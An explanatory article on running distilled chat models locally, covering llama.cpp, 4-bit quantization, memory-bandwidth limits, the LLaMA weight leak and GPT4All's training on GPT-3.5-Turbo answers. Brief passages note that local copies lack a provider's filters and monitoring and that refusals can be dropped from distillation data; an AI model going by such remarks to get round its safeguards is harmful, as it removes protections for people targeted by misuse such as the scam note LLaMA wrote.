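# Running distilled chat models locally: llama.cpp, quantization and GPT4All

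## Chat models, their weights and the memory of a personal computer

A local chat model is a language model that answers questions and follows instructions on its user's own computer, without connecting to the company that trained it. Such models became practical for ordinary laptop owners in March 2023, when the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that runs Meta's language model LLaMA on a laptop processor, and the company Nomic AI released GPT4All, an offline assistant trained on answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. Until then, nearly everyone who used a capable chat model used one in its provider's data centre, where the provider could read requests, block some of them and change the model overnight. The provider can do none of this with a copy on a laptop. The difficulty in running a model there was the size of its file.

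### Tokens and weights

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. *N-gram Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), gives the example of an unfinished sentence about Walden Pond, whose water "is so beautifully ...". The next word is likely to be "blue", "green" or "clear", but not "refrigerator". In practice, models predict tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Meta's model, described in *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), splits every number into digits and breaks unfamiliar characters into bytes.

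To write a reply, the program turns the prompt into tokens and each token into a list of numbers. It combines those numbers with the model's weights, layer after layer (the smallest LLaMA has 32 layers), until it has a probability for each token in the vocabulary. It then picks one, usually by a random draw that favours the likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, so a reply of 300 tokens takes about 300 rounds. Engineers call this inference, which means running a trained model rather than training it.

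A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes each one as the strength of a connection between two nodes in a network. During training, the model repeatedly predicts text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. What the model learns, from French grammar to the date of the first moon landing, is spread across these numbers.

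Training takes far more computing than inference. Touvron and colleagues estimated that training the largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text would take about 21 days on 2,048 graphics processors (GPUs, chips built for many calculations at once). Inference needs only the finished model file and a machine that can hold it, so people who could never have afforded to train the model can still run it.

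Compression aside, LLaMA also suited small machines because its small models were trained for longer than the scaling advice of the time recommended. That advice was meant to produce the best model from a fixed training budget, and it recommended about 200 billion tokens for a model of 10 billion weights. Touvron and colleagues also considered the compute needed for inference. Training a small model for longer takes more compute than the advice allows, but the model then takes less compute each time someone uses it. They found their 7-billion-weight model still improving after a trillion tokens, and their 13-billion-weight model beat GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 175 billion weights, on most benchmarks. They had in mind running the 13-billion-weight model on a single data-centre GPU, but without the longer training, a model small enough for a laptop would hardly have been worth running there.

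### From base model to assistant

A model fresh from this training is a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might offer to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because on a random web page such a request could well appear in a list of similar ones. A version with further training replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back.

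LLaMA was also a base model, and its first users noticed that it continued text instead of following instructions. The programmer Simon Willison described his tests in *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro* (March 2023). When he entered an opening about the first man on the moon, the model correctly continued with Neil Armstrong, his age and the date. When he entered the heading of a step-by-step guide to raising the dead, which ChatGPT refused to write on ethical grounds, LLaMA produced something like a catalogue entry for an occult book. He could not find a prompt that made it summarize a text.

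The further training uses example conversations. In OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the company describes the steps behind InstructGPT, the model in Leike's example:

1. People wrote good answers to real customers' prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on these demonstrations.
2. People compared several of the model's answers, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict which one they would prefer.
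3. OpenAI used the second model's scores as a reward in more training.

All this took less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training. OpenAI explained this by saying that the procedure mostly unlocked abilities GPT-3 already had. Even so, raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the plain GPT-3 with 175 billion. The comparison used one company's prompts and did not prove that the small model knew as much as the large one, but it suggested that a modest base model could make a passable assistant.

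Models learn to refuse through the same kind of training. OpenAI warned that a model better at following instructions might also be easier to misuse, and that models would have to learn to refuse some instructions. This learned behaviour is stored in the weights along with everything else, which will matter once other people have the weights.

Writing thousands of good answers by hand is slow and expensive. Distillation avoids this by training a weaker model, the student, to imitate the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. This requires only the text of the answers, which a hosted service gives to every customer, and not the teacher's weights. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have distilled highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples. They also note that distillation cannot directly push the best models further, because it needs an existing teacher, but it can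 spread their abilities quickly, even when the teacher is closed. If the teacher's answers include refusals, the student learns those too unless someone removes them from the examples first.

### Why memory was the obstacle

The smallest LLaMA, known as 7B, has a little over 6.7 billion weights. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so the weights alone take up about 13.5 GB. At 4 bits each, they take up about 3.4 GB. A typical laptop of 2023 had 8 or 16 GB of memory, and its operating system and browser used some of that.

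Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to one of a small set of values. Memory use falls almost in proportion to the number of bits, but the rounding error makes the model's predictions somewhat worse.

The table below applies the same arithmetic to all four sizes of LLaMA. The last column lists the file sizes from llama.cpp's *quantize* documentation for the program's original 4-bit format. These are larger than the calculated 4-bit sizes because the file also contains scales, the numbers needed to approximately undo the rounding.

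| Model | Weights (billions) | At 16 bits | At 4 bits, without scales | 4-bit file in llama.cpp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 6.7 | 13.5 GB | 3.4 GB | 3.9 GB |
| 13B | 13.0 | 26 GB | 6.5 GB | 7.8 GB |
| 33B | 32.5 | 65 GB | 16 GB | 19.5 GB |
| 65B | 65.2 | 130 GB | 33 GB | 38.5 GB |

(The last column seems to count in binary gigabytes, which are about 7% larger than the decimal ones in the other columns.)

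The program needs memory for its working data as well as for the weights. *Llama 2 7B Chat ggml*, a set of quantized files of LLaMA's successor, allows about 2.5 GB on top of the file size. On that allowance, the 16-bit version of LLaMA 7B would take up all the memory of a 16 GB laptop, leaving none for the operating system. The 4-bit version would need roughly 6.5 GB, which fits comfortably on the 16 GB machine and just fits on an 8 GB one if the owner closes most other programs. The 13B model at 4 bits would need over 10 GB, so it would fit only on the larger laptop.

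The weights have to be in memory, even though a laptop's disk has room for them, because the model uses practically every weight to calculate each token (a word or part of a word). A program that left 13.5 GB of weights on the disk would have to read them again for every token, which would take seconds even with a fast disk.

Once a model fits in memory, its speed depends mostly on how fast the computer can read its weights. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy explained this in an August 2023 comment that Willison (2023) reposted. When a computer generates a single stream of text, its arithmetic units are idle most of the time while weights are read from memory. Karpathy compared Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU, with the M2 chip in a MacBook. The A100 could do about 200 times as much arithmetic but could read memory only about 20 times as fast, so he expected the laptop to be about 20 times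 slower rather than 200.

His figure for the M2 was 100 GB per second. Reading 13.5 GB for each token at that rate caps the chip at about seven tokens a second. At 3.4 GB the cap is near thirty. Timings in the llama.cpp documentation agree fairly well with this estimate. With the 7B model at 16 bits, going from four processor threads to eight only cut the time per token from 127 to 122 milliseconds, as one would expect if memory was the bottleneck. In the 4-bit format the times were 55 and 43 milliseconds. Quantization increased the model's speed by less than it reduced its size, presumably because unpacking the rounded weights takes extra arithmetic.

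### Measuring what the rounding costs

To say how much worse a quantized model is, developers mostly use perplexity. They take a reference text, have the model predict each token from the ones before it, and record the probability it gave to the token that really came next. For a text of N tokens with recorded probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

If a model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, the same as for an even choice among four options each time. Unequal probabilities can produce the same score. For three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

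In the same documentation, converting the 7B model from 16 bits to the original 4-bit format shrinks the file to little more than a quarter of its size and raises perplexity from 5.91 to 6.16. The loss in quality is small, since the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens falls only from 16.9% to 16.2%.

That loss is small, but it is measured only by perplexity. llama.cpp's *Perplexity* documentation warns against comparing the scores of different models, especially when they split text into tokens differently. It also notes that further training to make a model an assistant usually raises perplexity, even though people rate the answers more highly. The contributors therefore use perplexity mainly to compare a quantized base model with its 16-bit original, by convention on Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. Jurafsky and Martin call perplexity the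 standard intrinsic measure, meaning one that is independent of the model's use, and add that only a test on the actual task can show whether a change matters there. Refusing harmful requests is such a task, so a model's perplexity on Wikipedia text does not show whether quantization has changed its refusals.

### Hosted or local, open weights or open source

A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, which receive the user's text over the internet and send back only the reply. A local model runs on the user's own computer and needs no network connection once a copy of the weights is stored there.

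People often call any downloadable model "open source". Bengio and colleagues prefer "open-weight" for most of them, because their developers publish the weights but not the training data or training code. Open source software also normally has a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it with few conditions. Meta's Llama models don't meet either standard, because their licences restrict use and the only code Meta has released is for inference. The large language model BLOOM is more open. Its developers published the weights, data and code, but kept some restrictions on use.

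Open-weight models do not always run locally. Companies host many of them as paid services, and the largest are far too big for a personal computer. The first widely used local model, LLaMA, did not formally have open weights. Meta gave the weights to approved researchers, but within about a week copies were circulating on file-sharing networks, and people who had the file could run the model without a licence from Meta.

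A file of model weights contains only part of what a hosted service provides. In Bengio and colleagues' terms, ChatGPT is a system, meaning one or more models combined with a chat interface, content filters and other software. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that safety depends on how a company deploys a model as well as on the model's own behaviour, and it promised to continue reviewing applications, filtering outputs and monitoring for misuse. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model and any refusals it learned in training, but not the provider's surrounding software or monitoring. The developer cannot recall the copy or make its owner install a correction.

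## llama.cpp runs LLaMA on a laptop, March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. On 10 March, Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that ran the smallest LLaMA model on a MacBook. By then anyone could download the weights, although Meta had not intended that.

### The release and the leak

Meta offered LLaMA in four sizes under a noncommercial research licence "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse" (*Introducing LLaMA*, 2023). Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply, and Meta would decide case by case. Successful applicants received the weights themselves, so the arrangement depended on all of them keeping the files private.

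Meta's limits on access to the weights held for about a week. On 3 March someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). The link led to a torrent, a download that users' computers share without a central server. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* also dates the post to Friday, 3 March. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) dates it to Thursday evening, apparently 2 March, and gives the poster's name as "llamanon".

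The weights leaked eleven days before OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, although Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues (2023) wrote in *GPT4All* that the gap was less than a week. They cite an article The Verge published on 8 March, and probably mistook its date for the date of the leak.

Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement to Vice for *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, it acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended how it shared models with researchers. It also sent copyright notices to remove copies, and at least one repository went offline. Such notices can get copies removed from websites, but they do little to stop torrents and can't remove files people have already downloaded.

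Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all", since most of the public still could not use it but every malicious actor could. In June, US Senators Hawley and Blumenthal complained in a letter to Meta that LLaMA was available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight" (*Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, Senator Hawley's office, 2023). They described asking ChatGPT and LLaMA to write a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son who needs money. ChatGPT refused, but LLaMA wrote the note because it was a base model that had not been trained to refuse.

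In early March, though, many people who had obtained the LLaMA files could not get the model to run on a personal computer, as Justine Tunney, a programmer who later worked on llama.cpp, recalled (Tunney, 2023).

### Where the code came from

Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, had already written most of what he needed to run LLaMA on a laptop. In September 2022 he was working on GGML, a small C library for tensor arithmetic (calculations on large grids of numbers). He told the podcast The Changelog in March 2023 that GGML was a hobby project, and that when he was working on it in 2022 he had been a "non-AI-believer" who wondered why people put so much effort into neural networks. He wanted the library to use several processor cores at once and to control memory use strictly. According to the programmer's notes *GGML* (2023), it reserves one stretch of memory when a program starts and puts every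 tensor there.

A similar library by the programmer Fabrice Bellard partly inspired Gerganov to use GGML to run GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model. He posted the result online, and hardly anyone noticed. A day or two later OpenAI released Whisper, a model that transcribes speech. Whisper and GPT-2 are both transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and Gerganov thought he already had about 90% of the code for Whisper.

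The result was whisper.cpp, which loads OpenAI's weights unchanged and does in C the calculations that OpenAI's program does in Python. One of the podcast's hosts had needed about 20 hours to transcribe an episode on a Mac with OpenAI's version, and four or five minutes with Gerganov's. This comparison somewhat overstates whisper.cpp's speed advantage, because by default it used a method of choosing words that needed less computation, and the host suspected that he had set up the Python version badly.

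When LLaMA came out, GGML could already store weights in 4 bits, a feature Gerganov had been trying out for Whisper. He estimated that the 65B model would take about 40 GB in that form and so would fit on a large MacBook. He wrote the first version of llama.cpp on a Friday evening after work.

He started from GGML's example program for GPT-J, an openly licensed model with nearly the same structure. In a summary that *GGML* reproduces, he called the differences trivial: new normalization layers, one more tensor in part of each layer, no bias tensors (constants that other models add after multiplying), and a slightly different order of operations. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, was harder, and he settled for partial support. He never ran Meta's Python program, so he could not compare the two calculations step by step. He doubted whether his version was correct, but concluded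 from the text it produced that it had to be.

### The first weekend

Gerganov published the code just before nine in the evening, Sofia time, on 10 March. In the first README of *llama.cpp*, he wrote that the main goal was to run the model "using 4-bit quantization on a MacBook". The program needed no other software libraries and no graphics card. He also wrote that he had "no idea if it works correctly". He had tried only the 7B model, and its text usually degraded badly after 30 or 40 tokens. There was no Windows version, and quantized models did not yet work on Intel and AMD processors. He also did not know how much quantization reduced the quality of the text.

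Less than three hours later he fixed a bug in the calculation that encodes each token's position in the text. The bug may well have been why the output degraded. In a notice at the top of the *llama.cpp* page, Gerganov (2023) advised anyone seeing "garbage results" to update. He soon replaced the warning about degrading text with a sample of about 500 tokens, which opens with a sensible ten-step plan for building a website and ends by repeating itself about what a website is.

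Simon Willison began his notes on the program that evening in California, a little over nine hours after Gerganov's first commit, and had the 7B model running that night. Gerganov added support for the larger models overnight, California time, and Willison ran the 13B model on the morning of 11 March. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (2023), Willison compared the event to the open release of the image generator Stable Diffusion the year before. He wrote that he had expected to wait a few more years to run a GPT-3 class model on his own hardware.

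The output was uneven. *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro* includes a usable piece of Python code from the 7B model, along with its list of pun names for a coffee shop run by otters, which mentions stags, sheep and owls but no otters. Given a similar heading about beavers, the 13B model kept to beavers but eventually produced little except that word. Willison still considered this an improvement.

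Within days, people reported running LLaMA on smaller machines, and Willison added their reports to his article. On 12 March Artem Andreenko ran the 7B model on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, at about 10 seconds per token. On 13 March Anish Thite ran it on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token. A 300-token reply would take 50 minutes on the Raspberry Pi and over two hours on the phone, compared with about 16 seconds at the 54.5 milliseconds per token that Gerganov recorded in his README.

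Speeds on phones improved quickly, if the posts were right. In an interview recorded the day after GPT-4's release, a host of The Changelog said people were getting one token per second on a Pixel. Gerganov was less excited than his interviewers. He said he was working on llama.cpp mostly for fun and found Whisper much more useful because it solved a well-defined problem.

llama.cpp did not include LLaMA. Users had to find the weights themselves, from Meta or elsewhere, and put them in a folder. When asked about Meta's terms, Gerganov said that he had submitted the application form and was not distributing the model. Since the program contained none of Meta's weights, a takedown of the weights did not touch it, and it could later run any other model with a similar structure.

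### One run, step by step

The log in Gerganov's README and the file sizes in Willison's notes show what happens to the 7B model between the download and the first sentence it generates.

1. A Python script converts Meta's file into GGML's format. The weights still have 16 bits each, so a 13 GB file becomes another 13 GB file.
2. A second program quantizes the weights to 4 bits, with a shared scale for each small block of them, and writes a file of about 4.2 GB (3.9 GB in binary units). The user does this once and can then delete the larger files.
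3. The main program reserves memory and reads in the file's 291 tensors. This took 1.3 seconds on Gerganov's machine.
4. It splits the prompt into tokens. "Building a website can be done in 10 simple steps:" becomes 15 tokens, including a marker that opens the text. "Building" takes two of them and so does "10".
5. It passes the prompt through the model's 32 layers, by default eight tokens at a time.
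6. It generates the reply, passing only the newest token through the layers each time, until it reaches a set limit or the model produces a marker that ends the text.

To pick a token, the program first kept the 40 most likely candidates. It then narrowed these to the most likely ones that together made up 95% of the probability, and drew one at random. In the README's first example, the model continued the one-word prompt "If" with a short recommendation of the original Star Wars films, which included the phrase "you will be a little confusing", and stopped after about 60 tokens.

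The program saves two lists of 4,096 numbers each, the keys and values, for every token in every layer and reuses them for later tokens, so it does not have to reprocess the whole text each time. With 32 layers and four bytes per number, this cache grows by about 1 MB per token. The first version reserved half a gigabyte for it, enough for 512 tokens, a quarter of the text length LLaMA could handle.

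### Why one user can do without a graphics card

In step 6, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The processor has to fetch it from memory for that, and by the time the next token comes round it has to fetch it again, because a processor's own fast storage is far too small to hold gigabytes of weights. (The only large exception is the table that turns tokens into numbers. The program needs one row of it at a time, and the whole table is about 2% of the 7B model.) This sets a limit:

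tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights file

With its scales, the 4-bit file of the 7B model is 4.2 GB. At the 100 GB per second that Karpathy gave for the M2, reading it takes 42 milliseconds, so the chip can produce at most about 24 tokens per second. Larger files are slower in proportion:

| Model and format | File size | Most tokens per second at 100 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, 16 bits | 13.5 GB | 7.4 |
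| 7B, 4 bits | 4.2 GB | 24 |
| 13B, 4 bits | 8.4 GB | 12 |
| 33B, 4 bits | 21 GB | 4.8 |
| 65B, 4 bits | 41 GB | 2.4 |

(Sizes are in decimal gigabytes and include the scales.)

People read English at about five words per second, so the 33B model at 4 bits would generate text at roughly reading speed on such a machine. The 65B model would be slower than that, even with enough memory to hold it.

Real speeds fall below the limit. Gerganov's 54.5 milliseconds per token works out to reading 77 GB per second. The cache also adds to the reading. Once it holds 512 tokens, the program must read nearly 4.8 GB for each new token, and the limit drops from 24 to 21 tokens per second. This may partly explain why Gerganov's 500-token sample took longer per token, at 61 milliseconds, than his 60-token one.

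The arithmetic is modest by comparison. Each token takes two operations for each of the 6.7 billion weights, or about 13.5 billion operations. At the full 24 tokens per second, that is about 320 billion operations per second. Several laptop cores can do this together if each handles a few numbers per instruction, as they do when running GGML on Apple's chips. Most of a graphics card's extra capacity for arithmetic would go unused.

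The Raspberry Pi, by contrast, had too little memory. It had 4 GB, and the weights and cache together needed almost 4.8 GB. The operating system presumably had to keep moving part of the model to and from the storage card, which is much slower than memory. That would largely explain the 10 seconds per token.

Unlike generated tokens, the tokens of a prompt are all known in advance, so the program can fetch a weight once and use it for many of them. *What is your GPU*, a guide from the Belgian chip research centre imec, recommends looking at the number of operations per byte fetched from memory. With the 4.2 GB file, that number is about 3 for a single new token and about 1,600 for a 500-token prompt in one batch, where arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

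A processor that does 500 billion operations per second would take over 13 seconds to do the 6.7 trillion that the 500-token prompt needs. Reading the weights once takes 42 milliseconds. The first llama.cpp handled the prompt in batches of eight tokens, so it had to read the weights 63 times, but that still adds up to less than 3 seconds. A faster processor or a graphics card therefore shortens the wait before the first word, while faster memory speeds up the words after that. This is why *Performance of llama.cpp on Apple Silicon M-series*, the project's own comparison of Apple computers, measures prompt processing and text generation separately.

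Gerganov's experience with Apple's Accelerate library fits this account. The library had made whisper.cpp much faster at processing audio, which involves multiplying large matrices. In llama.cpp, he found no benefit from it when generating text, though he said he might not be using it properly.

Providers of hosted models get round the memory limit by serving many people at once. As imec explains, a data centre can generate the next token for a whole batch of users each time it reads the weights, although every user still needs a separate cache. This uses more of the GPU's arithmetic capacity and lowers the cost per user. At home, each read of the weights serves only one person, so the limit applies in full, but 10 or 20 tokens per second is enough for one person.

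### Memory mapping

Within days, llama.cpp supported Intel and AMD processors, Windows, and Android phones. By early April it had 19,000 stars on GitHub, and Nomic AI was using its code for GPT4All. (Gerganov's team joined the AI company Hugging Face in 2026.) The best-known change that spring was to how the program loads its weights.

At first, llama.cpp loaded the file with ordinary file reads. The operating system read the data from disk into its file cache, a part of memory for recently used files, and llama.cpp then copied it into its own memory. With both copies in memory, the 7B weights could temporarily take up 8.4 GB instead of 4.2 GB.

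With memory mapping, the program instead has the operating system present the file as though it were already in memory at a certain address. When the program first uses a weight, the operating system loads the small section of the file that contains it into its cache, and the program uses the cached data without making a copy. The cached data can stay in memory after the program closes, so if the user restarts llama.cpp soon afterwards, the weights are probably still there.

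This only works if the weights have the same layout on disk as in memory. The 7B file already did, and a contributor known as Slaren wrote the first version of mapping that the project adopted, which supported only that model. The larger models were harder because Meta had split their tensors across several files, some by rows and others by columns. Tunney changed the conversion script to join the pieces, which turned the 65B model's eight files into a single 38 GB file. People with older files had to convert them.

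Tunney announced on 5 April that LLaMA now loaded "100x faster using half as much memory". The hundredfold gain is possible only when the file is already in the cache. After a restart of the computer, the whole file must still be read from disk, since LLaMA uses every part of it as soon as it starts running. The 7B model had already loaded in 1.3 seconds on Gerganov's machine, so mapping could save little more than a second, though larger models had more to gain. Tunney also pointed out that users still had to wait for the program to process their prompt. Mapping halved memory use by removing the duplicate copy of the file, but the operating system could already discard its cached copy when memory ran short, which made the next start slow.

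At the same time, some users were making the much bolder claim that LLaMA must be sparse, meaning that it needed only a fraction of its weights for any given text. Their computers had reported less than 6 GB of memory in use while running the 30B model (Meta's 33B), whose 4-bit file is about 20 GB. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard called this a misunderstanding in a thread on 3 April (Howard (2023)). The blog post *mmap() and the confusion with LLaMa's sparsity* traces the mistake to htop, a program that lists memory use. Its figure left out the file cache, which held the mapped weights. LLaMA still used all its weights for every token. Tunney's announcement of 5 April recommended a PC with 32 GB of memory for the 30B model.

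Mapping lets a program open a file larger than the computer's memory, but disk speed then limits how fast the model runs. Gerganov's machine loaded the 7B file at about 3.2 GB per second. At that speed, reading all 20 GB of the 30B model would take around six seconds per token.

Some later models really are sparse in this sense. In a 2026 forum post, *I ran GLM-5.1 (754B, 176GB GGUF) on a 16GB RAM APU machine*, a user describes mapping a 176 GB file on a PC with 16 GB of memory. GLM-5.1 uses only about 40 billion of its 754 billion weights for any one token, so the computer can leave most of the file on the disk, but it still has to read from the disk whenever the next token uses weights that are not in memory.

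## GPT4All trains a local assistant on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers, March to October 2023

llama.cpp could run LLaMA on a laptop, but LLaMA only continued text and seldom did what its users asked. In the last days of March 2023 Nomic AI, a company that makes software for exploring large data sets, released a version that behaved more like ChatGPT. Its staff had tuned LLaMA 7B on more than 400,000 answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT at the time, and stored the result at 4 bits per weight so that it would run offline on an ordinary computer. They called it GPT4All. The recipe came from Stanford Alpaca, a LLaMA model that researchers had tuned on another OpenAI model's answers earlier that month.

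### Collecting and cleaning the answers

Between 20 and 26 March, Anand and colleagues at Nomic AI sent about a million prompts to GPT-3.5-Turbo and saved the replies. They used OpenAI's API, a paid interface for programs rather than people, and took the prompts from three public data sets:

- "unified chip2", a set of assistant-style requests from the open-data group LAION
- a random sample of programming questions from the website Stack Overflow
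- a sample of P3, a collection by the BigScience project that recasts academic language tests as prompts

The replies cost about $500, which works out at twenty for a cent.

The team then cleaned the data with Atlas, Nomic's own product, which draws a data set as a map with similar texts close together. They first removed pairs in which GPT-3.5-Turbo had failed to answer or had returned malformed text, which left 806,199 pairs. On the map, the P3 prompts formed large, dense clumps because many of them called for much the same short answer, often a single word. The team dropped all of P3, leaving a final training set of 437,605 pairs.

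A student model copies the length and form of its examples as well as their content, so one-word answers would have been poor training for a chat assistant. But P3 contained academic tests and was probably the part of the data closest to the reasoning tests the team later used to score its models.

### Training a small addition to LLaMA

Tuning all 6.7 billion weights of LLaMA 7B takes a lot of GPU memory, because the training algorithm keeps several extra numbers for each weight it adjusts. The team instead used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small addition to some of them:

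W′ = W + BA

W is one of the model's weight matrices, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. Their product has the same dimensions as W, but if r is 8, A and B together contain 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many as W. For each example, the model predicts GPT-3.5-Turbo's answer token by token, and the algorithm adjusts A and B to make that answer's tokens more likely.

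Nomic AI's *gpt4all-lora-epoch-3*, a close relative of the released model, stores its trained numbers in an 8.41 MB file. At two bytes each, that is about 4.2 million numbers, or one for every 1,600 weights in LLaMA 7B. This is consistent with a LoRA rank (r) of 8 applied to two matrices in each of the 32 layers.

The team needed several attempts, which it recorded in a log, Nomic AI's *Training Trials and Tribulations of gpt4all*. The first model, trained on about 700,000 examples that still included P3, wrote a working Python script to reverse a string and then kept repeating its answer. The team had used the same marker for the end of a text and for the padding that fills up short examples, so the model had never learned to stop. Untuned LLaMA did far worse on the same request, writing dozens of times that the string should be reversed in place. The second model did stop, but a bug had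 duplicated the data, so it had trained on everything twice. After fixing the bug, the team found the answers slightly poorer.

For the main release, *gpt4all-lora*, Nomic AI dropped P3 and made four passes over the data. The team thought three passes gave the best perplexity and samples, but published that version separately. They also tried adjusting all of LLaMA's weights instead of using LoRA. That training diverged during the second pass, and the model wrote worse text than it had after the first.

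Anand and colleagues report that the whole project took about four days of work, $800 in GPU rental (including failed runs) and $500 in OpenAI API fees. Repeating the final run would take about eight hours on a machine with eight A100 GPUs and cost about $100. These costs were so low because Meta had already paid to train LLaMA, and OpenAI to train GPT-3.5-Turbo.

The team published a complete 4-bit file and a small program derived from llama.cpp for laptop users. In the project's README, Anand and colleagues wrote that the full model on a GPU "performs much better in our qualitative evaluations". The small increase in perplexity that llama.cpp's developers measured for 4-bit LLaMA would suggest a smaller difference. Anand and colleagues gave no figures, and their example for the GPU version used its own settings for choosing tokens, so quantization may not account for the whole difference.

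### Perplexity and reasoning scores

The team reported one test with the first release. They compared GPT4All with "alpaca-lora", a LoRA version of Alpaca that a user called chainyo had shared, by measuring how well each model predicted reference answers to prompts from Self-Instruct, an earlier research project on training models to follow instructions. GPT4All generally predicted the answers better, with lower perplexities.

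The models had very large perplexities on a few tasks, and the team counted anything above 100 as 100, so the comparison doesn't show how badly each model did on its worst tasks. It is fairer than many perplexity comparisons because both models came from LLaMA and split text into the same tokens. But it measures only how well they predicted someone else's answers, not how good their own answers were. Anand and colleagues called the evaluation "in no way exhaustive".

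In April, *GPT4All-J* (Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2023) added seven standard tests of common-sense reasoning, including BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), HellaSwag (picking the likeliest continuation of a description) and ARC (school science questions). The table compares the average scores of Nomic's models, including two that it released later in the spring, with those of the untuned models they came from. The figures are from Anand and colleagues' history of the project, published later in 2023.

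| Model | Base model | Average score | Base model's average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT4All 7B | LLaMA 7B | 60.3 | 61.0 | −0.7 |
| GPT4All-J v1.0 | GPT-J | 58.2 | 58.4 | −0.2 |
| GPT4All-J v1.1 | GPT-J | 57.8 | 58.4 | −0.6 |
| GPT4All-J v1.2 | GPT-J | 58.6 | 58.4 | +0.2 |
| GPT4All-J v1.3 | GPT-J | 58.1 | 58.4 | −0.3 |
| GPT4All Snoozy 13B | LLaMA 13B | 65.3 | 63.0 | +2.3 |

OpenAI's text-davinci-003, an older relative of GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaged 75.7.

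LLaMA 7B did slightly worse on these tests after training on 437,605 answers from a stronger model. An Alpaca LoRA model, perhaps not the same one as in the perplexity test, averaged 62.8, beating GPT4All and reversing the earlier result.

The tests suggest that GPT4All 7B could not reason any better than LLaMA 7B. They don't show that the tuning failed, because the team had tuned LLaMA to answer requests and the tests did not measure that. In such tests the software usually compares the probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers, so a base model can do well without being able to hold a conversation.

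Snoozy is less of an exception than it looks, because nearly all of its gain over untuned LLaMA 13B comes from BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Snoozy scored 83.3 on BoolQ and LLaMA scored 68.5. On the other six tests, Snoozy averaged 62.3 and LLaMA 62.0. Training on question answering may well help with BoolQ even if the model has learned nothing new about the world.

The averages also understate the gap with OpenAI's models. Anand and colleagues noted that Nous-Hermes2, another group's model and the best their software supported in August 2023, reached over 92% of text-davinci-003's average. Most of these tests offer two or four options, so random guessing would average about 36. Counting only the points above that, Nous-Hermes2 reached about 86% of text-davinci-003's score, and GPT4All 7B about 62%.

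### Manner or ability

Two months after GPT4All came out, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested what a student model learns from its teacher in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. The researchers, all at the University of California, Berkeley, listed GPT4All among the attempts to imitate ChatGPT across all kinds of tasks. They trained their own student models rather than testing GPT4All, so that they could vary the size of the base model and the amount of data separately.

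The student models were GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights and LLaMA 7B and 13B. Most of the training data came from conversations with ChatGPT that people had shared online, up to 150 million tokens of them. About 70 crowd workers then compared answers to 255 new prompts without knowing which model had written which. They rated roughly 70% of the best student model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's ratings showed the same pattern.

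On tests with known answers, covering general knowledge, programming and factual questions, the student models did no better than the untuned models. Training on more conversations did not improve their results, but using a larger base model did.

Gudibande and colleagues attribute the contradiction to style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, untuned LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the student with the most data 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT itself also used a list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, about two reinforcement learning methods, the student's answer had the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but was completely wrong. A crowd worker who did not know the subject, or had only a few minutes, could easily have preferred it.

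A sample that Anand and colleagues chose for GPT4All's README has the same problem. When asked for instructions for leg raises, the model produced thirteen numbered steps about standing with bent knees, lifting the heels and keeping the elbows locked, none of which involved raising a leg.

The Berkeley researchers also tried a narrower kind of imitation, training student models only on 6,000 short factual questions with answers, all written by ChatGPT in the style of the Natural Questions test. The table gives the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly.

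| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Shared ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The researchers concluded that a student can acquire one specific skill far more easily than a teacher's whole range.

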